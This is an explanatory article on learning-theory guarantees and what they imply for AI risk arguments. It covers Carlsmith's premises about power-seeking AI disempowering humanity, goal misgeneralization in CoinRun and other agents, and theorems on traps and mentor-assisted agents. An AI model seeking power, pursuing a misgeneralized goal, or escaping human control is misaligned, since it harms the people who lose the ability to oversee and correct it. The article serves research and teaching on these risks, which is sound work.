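# Formal guarantees for learning algorithms and what they show about AI risk

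## What a proof about a learning algorithm says, and what a risk argument says

In machine learning, a program derives a rule from examples, or from trial and error, instead of a programmer writing the rule by hand. A *formal guarantee* is a theorem that a learning algorithm, or the model it returns, has a certain property whenever a list of assumptions holds. Most claims about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) rest instead on a *risk argument*, a chain of premises that ends in a claim about the likelihood or severity of harm from AI. Its support is usually a mix of experiments, comparisons and informed guesses. Theorems and risk arguments now often appear together. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, traces one family of theorems about AI risk to the failure of informal arguments to persuade sceptics.

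### The parts of a learning problem

A *learning algorithm* is a procedure that takes data or feedback and returns a model or a policy. In the simplest setting, supervised learning, the data are examples with the right answers attached, called *training data*. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) introduces this setting with an example that is essentially about a teacher who wants to predict from homework grades which students will pass the final exam. Last year's grades and exam results are the training data. A *hypothesis* is a candidate rule, such as a threshold grade above which the teacher expects a pass. The *hypothesis class* is the set of all rules the algorithm could return. A *loss function* assigns a number to each prediction according to how wrong it is. The most common one in theory assigns 1 to a wrong answer and 0 to a right one, so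 the average loss is the error rate.

Every hypothesis then has two error rates. The training error is its error rate on the examples in hand, which anyone can compute. The true error is its error rate on new cases from the same source. The teacher cares about the true error, but nobody can observe it directly.

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts without being given the correct answers. Its situation (its *state*) changes as it acts, and a *reward function* scores the states or actions. The algorithm returns a *policy*, a rule that fixes which action the agent takes in each state. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) treats both learning from correct answers and reinforcement learning as the problem of finding the function in a given class that does best on an objective, whether the score comes from a loss or a reward.

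### The form of a guarantee

A typical guarantee is that, for every distribution of a given kind, the error is at most ε (epsilon) with probability at least 1 − δ (delta), where ε and δ are small numbers. Each part of this guarantee limits what a user may conclude.

The distribution is how often each kind of case occurs with each answer. Nobody knows it for homework grades, let alone for human language, so a guarantee that covers every distribution is very useful. The phrase "of a given kind" narrows the guarantee somewhat, because it refers to restrictions such as independence between examples.

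The probability 1 − δ is over the random draw of the training data. As Seldin points out, a fair coin can land heads 1,000 times in a row. A training set that unrepresentative would mislead any algorithm. δ is an upper bound on the chance of drawing such a training set, not the chance that the finished model will fail on a given day.

The last part, "at most ε", limits the model's average error. A model with a true error of 1% can still get every case of one rare kind wrong, as long as that kind makes up no more than 1% of cases. If those cases are the dangerous ones, a low average error is little evidence that the model is safe.

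Guarantees come in several main types. Generalization bounds limit the gap between training error and true error. Regret bounds apply to learners that act while they learn, and limit how much worse the learner does over time than the best policy in a comparison class. Convergence results show that a procedure approaches a particular solution, such as one with the lowest attainable loss, as its steps or data grow without limit. Posterior consistency applies to Bayesian learners, which assign probabilities to many hypotheses and update them with evidence. It means that probability concentrates on the true hypothesis as data accumulate, which happens under suitable conditions that include having the true hypothesis among those considered.

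Impossibility theorems instead prove that no procedure of a defined kind can have a given property in every case. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives a classic example. Some hypothesis classes are so rich that, for any size, there is a set of that many inputs for which the class contains a rule matching every possible pattern of yes and no answers. No algorithm can learn such a class from a fixed number of examples under every distribution, because the answers on the inputs it has not seen could still be anything.

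### One guarantee worked through

The simplest generalization bound has a proof short enough to follow in full. Let the hypothesis class H contain a finite number |H| of yes-or-no rules, and let there be n training examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the training error and the true error of every rule in H differ by at most

√( (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2n )

where ln is the natural logarithm.

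Zhao's proof has three steps. The first considers a single rule chosen before anyone sees the data. The rule is either right or wrong on each of the n training examples, so its training error is the fraction of heads in n independent flips of a coin that lands heads with probability equal to the rule's true error. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about such averages, implies that the training error and the true error differ by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2nε²).

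The second step accounts for the learning algorithm picking its rule after seeing the data. Seldin compares this to choosing an archer for a competition based on one trial shot each. The more poor archers there are, the more likely it is that one of them gets lucky. Similarly, the probability that at least one of the |H| rules looks misleadingly good or bad is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, 2|H|e^(−2nε²). The third step is to set that sum equal to δ and solve for ε, which gives the formula.

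With 2^20 hypotheses (a little over a million), δ = 0.05 and 10,000 examples, ln|H| is 13.86 and ln(2/δ) is 3.69. Their sum, 17.55, divided by 20,000 is 0.00088, and the square root of that is 0.0296, so the gap is at most about 3 percentage points. If the algorithm returns a rule with 5% training error, its true error is between about 2% and 8%, unless the training set is one of the up to 5% for which the bound fails.

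For one rule fixed in advance, the gap would have been 1.4 points. Searching through a million rules only about doubles it, because the gap depends on the logarithm of the number of rules. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so bringing it down to 1 point for the million rules takes about 88,000 examples.

The logarithm stops helping when the class grows exponentially with the data. Seldin imagines 2n students and an algorithm that must predict from a student's ID number whether their birthday falls on an even or an odd day. The class contains all 2^(2n) ways of assigning "even" or "odd" to the students. After the algorithm has seen n students, some rule fits them perfectly but is no better than guessing on the other n, so its true error is at least 25% on average. The formula's bound on the gap is more than 80 percentage points, which is correct but almost useless. The same kind of counting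 often produces a *vacuous bound* for large neural networks, meaning one that is true but excludes nothing.

### What the proof assumed

The proof leaned on the following:

- The training examples are independent draws from one distribution.
- New cases come from that same distribution.
- The class H is finite, and complete before anyone looks at the data.
- The loss lies between 0 and 1.

Seldin warns that the results are not valid if either of the first two assumptions fails. A language model trained on The Wall Street Journal can do much worse on Twitter, although both are in English. Using a model can also break the second assumption. A program that forecasts congestion on a network link may be accurate until operators reroute traffic in response to its forecasts, which makes the forecasts wrong.

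Failures of the third assumption are harder to notice. When many research groups try their algorithms on one public dataset and publish the best result, the relevant class is the union of everything they tried, which nobody has written down. For this reason, Seldin considers many popular public datasets heavily overfitted, meaning that the winning rules fit those examples better than new ones.

A bound that looks tight for error rates can be worthless when the loss measures the harm someone wants to avoid. In Seldin's fire alarm example, a missed fire costs 3,000,000 Danish kroner, the value of the house, and a needless call to the fire brigade costs 2,000. When that loss is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the 3-point gap from the worked example corresponds to roughly 89,000 kroner per prediction, while calling the brigade every time would cost at most 2,000 per prediction.

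The proof did not need *realizability*, the assumption that the true description of the world is among the hypotheses. Zhao shows that, with this assumption, a rule with no training errors has a true error of at most (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/n. For the numbers above, this is 0.17%, compared with 3% without the assumption. The mathematics is equally sound in both cases, but the tighter bound depends on realizability, which data can refute but not establish.

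### A risk argument in the same form

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) is the best-known attempt to write out a risk argument premise by premise. It concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion; that make and carry out plans; and whose models of the world represent what gaining power over people would achieve. Its six premises all concern the period up to 2070, and each is conditional on the earlier ones. Carlsmith gave each premise a credence, or degree of belief. The table below uses Thorstad's short names for the premises, and its last column lists the kinds of support that could bear on each.

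| Premise | Credence (April 2021) | Support it could have |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility: building such systems becomes feasible and affordable | 65% | Measurement of capabilities; judgement about trends |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | Measurement of what firms build and buy; judgement |
| Alignment difficulty: systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Proof about idealized training; measurement on existing models |
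| Power-seeking: some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Proof about idealized agents; measurement; analogy |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | Analogy with earlier technologies; judgement |
| Catastrophe: that loss destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | Judgement about values |

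The product of the six numbers is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. In the worked example, δ = 0.05 was a choice, and the proof established what followed from it. Carlsmith's estimate is instead a degree of belief, and doubling the third credence alone would double it. Carlsmith calls the six numbers unstable and names several ways they could mislead. People may not properly imagine what they would believe once the earlier premises had come true. Splitting an argument into more steps tends to lower the product. A catastrophe of this kind could also happen even if some of the premises were false, so the product is a lower bound on the risk that the credences imply.

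A proof can establish only some steps of a risk argument. It can show that agents of a precisely defined kind tend to have some property, but not that the systems companies deploy are agents of that kind. Theorems of this sort bear on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that power is useful for a wide range of goals. A proof also cannot establish the argument's last premise, which Thorstad notes some philosophers could reject because they think that adding new lives does not make the world better.

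Measurements give more support to the argument's middle premises, which concern misalignment and power-seeking. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, sorted the support for these premises into empirical findings, conceptual arguments and expert opinion. The empirical findings strongly supported one point, that AI systems often satisfy an objective as written but miss its purpose. For example, a health-care screening system from 2019 had learned to predict costs. Because less money goes to the care of Black patients, it rated them less sick than white patients even when they had more chronic illnesses. The misspecified objective caused real harm, but the damage was far below a trillion dollars and involved no pursuit of power. As of October 2023, Hadshar had found no public example of misaligned power-seeking. Two years later, Maier and colleagues cited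 several experiments that they regard as precursors of a loss of control.

The argument gets much of its intuitive force from analogy. Humans are more intelligent than chimpanzees and control their fate, so perhaps humans should hesitate to build something more intelligent than themselves. Carlsmith calls this "suggestive, but far from airtight", since chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice but never controlled their fate, and chimpanzees did not design humans. Other analogies are more reassuring. Nuclear accidents led countries to cut back on nuclear power, and serious AI failures might prompt a similar correction before the fifth premise came true.

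The rest is a matter of judgement. Hadshar interviewed six researchers, none of them sceptics. One gave conceptual arguments about 60% of the weight and empirical examples 40%, but admitted to more or less making the figures up. Some of what now rests on judgement could become measurable. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) looks for gaps in a similar argument and finds that several are questions of quantity, such as how closely an AI system's goals must match human ones for the outcome to be acceptable. Grace adds that the gaps may be fillable.

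### The linking assumption

Suppose the teacher has a proof that the exam predictor errs in at most 8% of cases, and then the school changes the syllabus. The theorem is still true, but it no longer applies because next year's students do not come from last year's distribution. The belief that they would was a *linking assumption*, an unproved premise that connects the mathematical objects in a theorem to a real system.

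Applying a theorem to the world always involves at least one step that the theorem does not prove. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a paper on formal limits for AI agents, credits Smith (1985) with the general point that a proof connects a system to a model of that system and does not cover the step from the model to the world. Checking the proof by computer does not remove that step. *AutoAssumption* (2026) uses Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof, to find new algorithms for running machine-learning systems, but a person must still confirm that the formal problem statement matches what people in the field mean. The paper also treats the quality of a language model's answers as something that only a benchmark can measure, because that quality depends on statistics of the data that nobody fully understands.

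Engineers who prove things about physical machines face the same difficulty. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025) surveys the assumptions behind guarantees for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment. For every type of guarantee, the most common assumptions concern how the engineers simplified the system and whether their model of it is valid. Assumptions about perception appear less often in safety guarantees than expected, which suggests that many of those guarantees don't state the link between reliable sensing and safe behaviour.

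Arguments for danger depend as much as arguments for safety do on the steps that connect mathematics to conclusions about real systems. Maier and colleagues first show algebraically that a trained model's shortfall from the best possible function is the sum of three parts, due to the limits of the hypothesis class, the finite data and the imperfect search. They then move to theorems about strong optimization of a flawed objective, and from those to irreversible loss of control. The algebra is beyond dispute. But they qualify the claim that real systems fall under the worst case of those theorems with the words "plausibly represents the default", and the final step, to loss of control, is conditional on instrumental convergence. The conclusion can be no more certain than those two steps.

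A harm can be probable even if nobody has proved that it will happen. The bound for finite classes does not apply when a model trained on The Wall Street Journal is used on Twitter, so it does not predict that the model will perform poorly there, but anyone with experience would still expect it to. A *failure scenario* is a described path to harm whose steps are possible but whose probability nobody has established. It may be very unlikely or almost inevitable, and only other evidence can establish which. Hadshar judged the evidence on misaligned power-seeking "concerning but inconclusive", too thin for great confidence either that the existential risk is large or that there is none.

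## Generalization bounds for language models and failures in new situations

The finite-class bound was useless for a class containing every way of assigning birthdays to students, and large neural networks are almost as flexible. In 2017 Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of training images with random ones and found that standard image classifiers could still fit them perfectly. No classifier can beat guessing on new images whose labels are random. A bound that depends only on the class of networks has to cover this case, so it must allow a gap between perfect accuracy on the training images and chance accuracy on new ones. The classical bounds were vacuous for deep networks because they had to allow the same gap when the labels were correct, even though the same networks then do well on new images.

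### Short descriptions and tight bounds

A bound can avoid this problem by depending on the particular model that training returns. Before anyone sees the data, fix a code that describes each possible model as a string of bits, with no description forming the beginning of another. Few models have short descriptions, so it is unlikely that one of them fits a large training set by luck. The proof for finite classes gave every rule an equal share of the failure probability δ. Here a model with a k-bit description gets a share of 2^(−k)δ, and the shares still add up to at most δ. For n training examples and a loss between 0 and 1, the result is

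true error ≤ training error + √( (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

If a model has a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), each stored in 16 bits, and is trained on 10 million documents, then k is 16 billion and k ln 2 is about 11.1 billion. Dividing by 20 million gives 555, and the square root is 23.5. No error rate exceeds 1, so the bound is vacuous. Compressing the model to 8 million bits, or one megabyte, lowers the bound on the gap to 0.53. A compressed model with a training error of 40% then has a true error of at most 93%, so the bound rules out only error rates above that. Lowering the bound on the gap to 5 percentage points would require a description of about 72,000 bits, or 9 kilobytes.

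The formula also gives the right answer for random labels. Anyone who has the images can recover 50,000 memorized labels by running the network, so the network's description usually can't be much shorter than the labels. With ten classes, the labels take about 166,000 bits, and the formula's bound on the gap is 1.07.

### From documents to tokens

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, used this approach to obtain the first non-vacuous bounds for language models. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. If the token that actually follows had probability p, the loss is log₂(1/p) bits. Assigning equal probability to each of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 15.62 bits per token, so a bound is non-vacuous only if it is below that figure.

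Text violates two of the formula's assumptions. Neighbouring tokens depend on each other, so Lotfi and colleagues counted whole documents as the examples. The loss also has no upper limit, because p can be arbitrarily small. They fixed this by mixing the model's predictions with a small, equal probability for every token.

Their compression method, SubLoRA, constrains the model from the start of training. It keeps the random initial parameters fixed and adds updates built from small matrices. A fixed random projection generates the entries of those matrices from a much shorter list of numbers. A random seed reproduces the initial parameters and the projection, so only the short list needs encoding, after its numbers are rounded to a few levels (*quantization*). The compressed GPT-2 did much worse on held-out text than an ordinary one, with a loss of 10.53 bits against 4.35, and it often produced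 ungrammatical sentences.

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) removed the need for such severe compression by counting tokens instead of documents. The difference between the loss on each token and its expected loss given the preceding text averages zero, whatever that text is. These differences form a *martingale difference sequence*, and Azuma's inequality limits how far their average can be from zero, even when the tokens are not independent. The number n could then rise to 1.2 trillion, the number of tokens in the Amber dataset, and quantizing a finished model was enough compression. The table gives the main results of both papers.

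| Model | Examples counted | Bound (bits per token) | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, without SubLoRA | Documents | 70.76 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 small, SubLoRA | Documents | 12.12 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 small, quantized | Tokens | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2-7B, 2 bits per parameter | Tokens | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2-70B, 2 bits per parameter | Tokens | 6.39 | 14.97 |

The larger LLaMA2 model has the weaker bound because its description is ten times as long. With 1.2 trillion tokens, the formula above gives a gap in the error rate of about 6 points for a description of 14 billion bits and about 20 points for one of 140 billion bits.

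### Tighter bounds in 2025 and 2026

One way to improve these results is to change the inequality. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) uses one that accounts for how much the loss varies from token to token. The leading term of the resulting bound grows with the description length per token instead of its square root, which makes the bound much tighter when that ratio is small (0.01 is a tenth of its square root). For a typical model with 20 training tokens per parameter, the estimated gap is about 2.6 bits per token, on top of a training loss of roughly 2.9.

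Another way is to find a shorter description. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model by how it learned. A student model generates candidate training texts, and a teacher model trained on real data picks which of them the student trains on. Anyone who has the initial student and the list of picks can rebuild the final student. Recording a pick takes few bits when the two models nearly agree, so the length of the list doesn't depend directly on the number of parameters. For models of up to a billion parameters, the resulting bounds beat those from 4-bit quantization, even assuming quantization does no damage. They also tightened as models and datasets grew together. Producing the list could take impractically long, but the theorem only requires that a short description exist.

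*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs (2026)* measures a model's complexity by its active internal features, but this new method does not give a tighter bound. Its bound for GPT-2 small is 14.84 bits, which is barely better than guessing.

Bounds now also cover models trained with reinforcement learning, the stage of training that gives many language models their reasoning skills. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. They then transferred its skills to a copy in which training could change very few numbers. Only the changes count towards k, because the base model is fixed in advance. The guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the copy's measured accuracy,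 and 9 to 51 points above the base model's. The bounds are tight, but they assume that the base model is independent of the sampled tasks. If those tasks included public problems that were also in the base model's earlier training data, the proof would not apply as it stands.

The same counting argument can limit the overfitting that comes from trying many ideas on one dataset. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit (2026)* considers an AI research agent that experiments freely against a validation set and then sends a short message to a second system. The second system builds a model from the message without seeing the validation set. The bound depends on the number of possible messages and the number of validation examples, but not on how many experiments the agent ran. For a message of 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, and 10,000 validation examples, the gap between the model's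 performance on the validation set and on new data is at most about 17 points.

### What the bounds cover

All of these bounds concern average performance on data drawn in the same way as the training data. The token-level bounds cover even less, because they hold the dataset's contexts fixed and treat only the next token as newly drawn, so they don't apply to new contexts. Lotfi and colleagues reply that many different tokens could usually follow a given context, so memorization alone would not produce a good bound. They also report that an estimate of the bounded quantity has a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other language tasks. This is weak evidence because the figure comes from four sizes of GPT-2, and larger models in a family tend to improve on most measures at once.

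The bounds also apply to the compressed model. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification (2025)* notes that a bound for a 2-bit version of LLaMA2 may not hold for the original, which people may use instead.

### An agent that ran past the coin

A model can satisfy a guarantee on its training distribution and still fail badly elsewhere. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game with program-generated levels. The agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end. *CoinRun (2023)*, a later study with the same set-up, gives the scale of training as 100,000 levels and 200 million time steps.

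Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random. The agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but acts as if it had a different goal from the one its reward encoded. When they made the wall at the end passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, so it had apparently learned to move right.

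The reward was correct throughout, and the experiment doesn't contradict any generalization bound. "Go to the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward on every training level, so no amount of data from those levels can distinguish them. A bound could correctly guarantee that the agent earns high reward on new levels that also have the coin at the end.

Training sometimes produces better behavior than a bound can guarantee. When 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent pursued the coin far more reliably. A policy that always moves right would fail on at most 2% of the training levels, so a guarantee with a margin of 3 percentage points could not rule it out.

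*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports similar failures in other systems. One agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following and collected penalties, although it could observe the penalties. An agent that wandered at random would usually have scored about zero, so the trained agent's competence made its score worse. The language model Gopher was given ten examples in which it had to ask for two unknown values before doing a sum. Given a sum with no unknowns, it still asked questions like "What's 6?"

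An agent can also cause the shift itself. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in short episodes of a game full of monsters, where collecting shields was useful. In longer episodes, the agent destroyed the monsters and no longer needed shields, but it kept collecting them, so it collected fewer of the apples that earned reward. Shah and colleagues also describe how much more capable systems could cause catastrophes by failing in a similar way. These catastrophes are hypothetical, but the experiments show that the mechanism exists.

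### Theorems for distribution shift

Guarantees under distribution shift exist, but each needs some information about the new situation. The simplest assumes that no kind of case is more than c times as common in deployment as in training. The error rate in deployment is then at most c times the true error rate on the training distribution. In the original CoinRun experiment, training included no levels with the coin away from its usual place, so no finite c exists. If the coin is placed randomly in 2% of training levels and in all test levels, c is 50. A 1% failure rate on the training distribution then guarantees only that the agent fails on at most half of the test levels.

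Labelled examples from the new situation give a much stronger result. Zhu and colleagues point out that the penalty for description length disappears if the choice of model didn't depend on those examples. That leaves the bound for one rule fixed in advance, which has a gap of 1.4 points for 10,000 examples. This amounts to testing the model, and it requires knowing the new situation well enough to sample from it.

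A third kind of theorem covers many shifts at once. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret (2025)* considers a fixed set of possible levels and measures a policy's *regret*, or how far it falls short of the best possible reward. It proves that a policy is close to optimal under every distribution over those levels if and only if it approximately minimizes the worst expected regret. The condition is necessary because a distribution can put all its weight on the worst level. In CoinRun, "go right" would fail this test if the set included levels with the coin elsewhere. The theorem assumes that the designers' set includes the levels the agent will encounter, that the reward is correct on all of them, and that training finds such a policy.

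### Two opposite misreadings

A proof that a language model generalizes does not show that it will behave well when deployed, even without any distribution shift. The bounds concern how well a model predicts text, and a model that predicts human writing accurately will also reproduce its falsehoods and abuse. Lotfi and colleagues found weaker bounds for the chat versions of LLaMA2 than for the base models, because tuning for dialogue made the chat versions worse at predicting ordinary text. Ranking models for safety by these bounds would therefore favor the base models, which developers had not yet trained to be helpful.

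A language model can work well even when its generalization bound is vacuous. An ordinary GPT-2 small had a measured loss of 4.35, although its bound was 70.76 bits. Theory can still provide a tight guarantee for any fixed model, however many parameters it has, from a test on fresh examples, provided that deployment resembles the test.

Failures under distribution shift also follow patterns. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to pick up substitute goals that correlate with the reward in training and are easier to learn, and their experiments are consistent with this. Nobody can yet calculate how much variety in training will prevent it. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels made a large difference. In a maze game where the agent had to find a piece of cheese, it kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large region during training.

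## Regret bounds and mistakes that cannot be undone

The CoinRun agents learned in a simulation, where the game restarts after every failure. An agent that learns while acting in the world cannot restart, and the reward it loses through failures counts towards its regret, the total reward it loses compared with the best policy. Many learning algorithms have proven limits on their regret, but most of the proofs assume that no mistake is permanent.

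### A bound for a learner that explores

The standard setting is a *Markov decision process*, in which the current state and action fix the probabilities of the next state and the reward. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) analyses UCRL2, an algorithm that is initially given only the possible states and actions. UCRL2 works out which environments are statistically plausible given its observations, picks the one that would allow the highest average reward, and follows a nearly optimal policy for it. After enough new observations, it repeats the calculation. This optimism leads the algorithm to try actions it has rarely taken, because they could still turn out to be excellent.

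With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of UCRL2 after T steps is at most

34 · D · S · √( A T ln(T/δ) )

where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions in each state, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. D is the *diameter* of the environment. For each pair of states, take the policy that gets from the first to the second in the fewest steps on average. D is the largest of these averages.

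Ignoring the logarithm, the bound grows with √T, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. Suppose a learner's regret over a million steps is 10,000, an average loss of 0.01 a step. If its regret grows with √T, it will reach 100,000 after 100 million steps, an average of 0.001 a step.

With ten states, ten actions, a diameter of 20 and a failure probability δ of 0.05, the regret bound proved by Jaksch and colleagues is about 88 million for a million steps. This is vacuous, because a learner can lose at most 1 per step, or one million in total. The bound guarantees an average loss of at most 0.01 per step only after about 165 trillion steps. Jaksch and colleagues also proved that every algorithm has an expected regret of at least 0.015·√(DSAT), about 670 here, in some environment with the same diameter and numbers of states and actions. Tossou, Basu and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Near-optimal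 Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities*, found an algorithm that matches this rate up to logarithmic factors, but they still assume a finite diameter.

### One irreversible action

A finite diameter D means the learner can get from any state to any other. A bad action may take it to a poor part of the environment, but it can return within about D steps on average. If some state has no way out, D is infinite and the theorem does not apply.

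Suppose the best policy earns 1 at every step, and the learner that was losing 0.01 a step tries a new action at step 5,000. The action leads to a state where all later rewards are 0. The learner's regret over the million steps will be at least 995,000, and there may have been no sign of the danger in the first 4,999 steps. A mistake that is very hard to reverse has much the same effect. If recovery takes a billion steps on average, the theorem still applies, but its bound for the first million steps is vacuous.

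A better algorithm cannot remove this problem. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) describes two environments that look identical at the start. In one, action *a* gives a reward of 1 at every step, while action *b* leads to a *trap*, a state in which the reward is 0 forever. In the other, the two actions are swapped. Over T steps, a learner whose first action is *a* with probability p has an expected regret of about (1 − p)T in the first environment and pT in the second, so in at least one of them it loses, on average, about half or more of the available reward.

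Some theorems avoid the problem of irreversible mistakes by assuming that the learner is returned to its starting state at regular intervals. Others compare the learner only with what is still achievable from its current state, so a vehicle that has crashed and can no longer move incurs no further regret by standing still.

### Agents that must try everything

An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment with computable probabilities, its expected future reward approaches the best still achievable from its current situation. This is a weaker requirement than low regret, because an agent stuck in a trap can satisfy it. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that asymptotic optimality is nevertheless dangerous. For any event, such as the agent's destruction, with probability 1 the event either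 happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that the agent stops getting recurring, recognizable opportunities to cause it with at least some fixed probability.

The proof works because no amount of data can rule out a hidden reward. Suppose the agent tries some course of action only 50 times. Some computable environment matches everything it has observed, but gives the maximum reward forever after the 51st attempt. The agent must do well in that environment too, so it has to make the 51st attempt, and the same reasoning applies to every later one. If each attempt carries a 0.1% risk of destruction, the chance of surviving 10,000 of them is about 1 in 22,000.

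The theorem also assumes that no course of action in the true environment yields near-maximal reward forever, because an agent that found one could stop exploring. Existing asymptotically optimal agents try everything even without this assumption.

"Becomes inaccessible" covers very different cases. A chess program that could never destroy itself satisfies the theorem without losing anything. For an advanced agent in the physical world, Cohen and colleagues describe the same outcome as incapacitation, since the agent would have to lose much of its ability to act for its destruction to become inaccessible.

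No real system is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, and a sensible one would not try to be. As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but he never tested it. A Bayesian agent can also decide against an experiment. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between a sure reward of 0.5 and an action that might start giving a reward of 1 at some unknown time. Trying the action once early on is worthwhile, but after a failed attempt at step 100, the probability that it will never give that reward is about 99%, and trying again is no longer worth giving up the sure 0.5.

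The theorem shows that if destruction remains possible, an agent can't be both safe and certain to learn every environment, so designers must choose between the two. It does not establish when a disaster would happen or that any deployed system will destroy itself.

### Asking for help

Kosoy's solution is to let the agent hand over any action to an advisor and watch what the advisor does. The advisor must never enter a trap, and in every state it must have at least a small probability of taking an optimal action. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor, one of which is true. It samples a hypothesis according to its current probabilities and follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action is safe,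 because the advisor never enters a trap. Otherwise, the agent lets the advisor act. The agent also drops very improbable hypotheses, which leaves a small chance of error.

If the agent plans over roughly H steps, its regret grows like H^(3/4) and the number of delegations like H^(1/4). Ignoring constant factors, a horizon of 100 million steps gives a regret of a million, or an average loss of 0.01 per step, and 100 delegations. But a list of a thousand hypotheses contributes a factor of more than 30,000, which would make the regret bound vacuous at this horizon.

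Cohen and colleagues proved a related result for an agent they call Mentee, which works even in environments without a finite list of states. In the limit, it performs at least as well as its mentor and almost never defers to it. Like Kosoy's agent, it needs realizability.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, used similarity between situations instead. At each step, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who demonstrates an action. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, but the agent never observes this probability. The product of these probabilities is the chance of getting through all T steps safely. Their key assumption is *local generalization*, which means that copying what the mentor would do for another input at distance d adds at most L·d to the risk, for some constant L.

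Even with this assumption, if the number of questions the agent asks its mentor grows more slowly than T, then in the worst case the agent becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have been certain to avoid. For example, suppose the numbers between 0 and 1 are divided into 10,000 equal sections, and a coin toss decides which of two actions is right in each. With L = 1, the wrong action can carry a risk of 0.00005 in the middle of a section, falling to zero at its edges. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million steps learns about at most 1,000 sections and has to guess in the others. It will be wrong about 450,000 times, at an average risk of 0.000025, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

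The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues give two alternative conditions:

- The class has a finite *Littlestone dimension*. This is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible learner when some policy in the class is always right.
- The class has a finite *VC dimension*, meaning that it can match every pattern of answers only on sets of inputs up to some size, and the inputs are not too concentrated in any small region.

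Under either condition, both the total extra risk of catastrophe and the share of steps on which the algorithm asks for help go to zero as the number of steps, T, grows. The algorithm gives each policy a weight, lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the mentor, and usually follows a policy drawn at random according to the weights. This limits the number of mistakes. To limit the risk of each mistake, the algorithm also asks for help if the mentor has never demonstrated the proposed action for a sufficiently similar input. The total risk can fall even as T grows because the algorithm is given T in advance and requires closer similarity when T is larger.

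### Results from 2025 and 2026

In the 2024 model, the agent only had to avoid catastrophe. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent can also earn nearly as much reward as its mentor in an environment with traps and infinitely many states. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state and then moves through the environment separately. If the agent falls into a trap and the mentor doesn't, every later step adds to the agent's regret.

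The share of steps on which the learner asks a question falls in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. The table shows how slowly it falls, ignoring constant factors.

| Dimensions | Share of steps with a question, for a million steps | Steps needed to bring the share down to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10^8 |
| 10 | 53% | 10^44 |
| 100 | 93% | 10^404 |

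Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It must also measure the distance between states perfectly, which in effect means always recognizing an unfamiliar situation. With a measure based on raw pixels, CoinRun's test levels might well have counted as familiar, since only the coin had moved.

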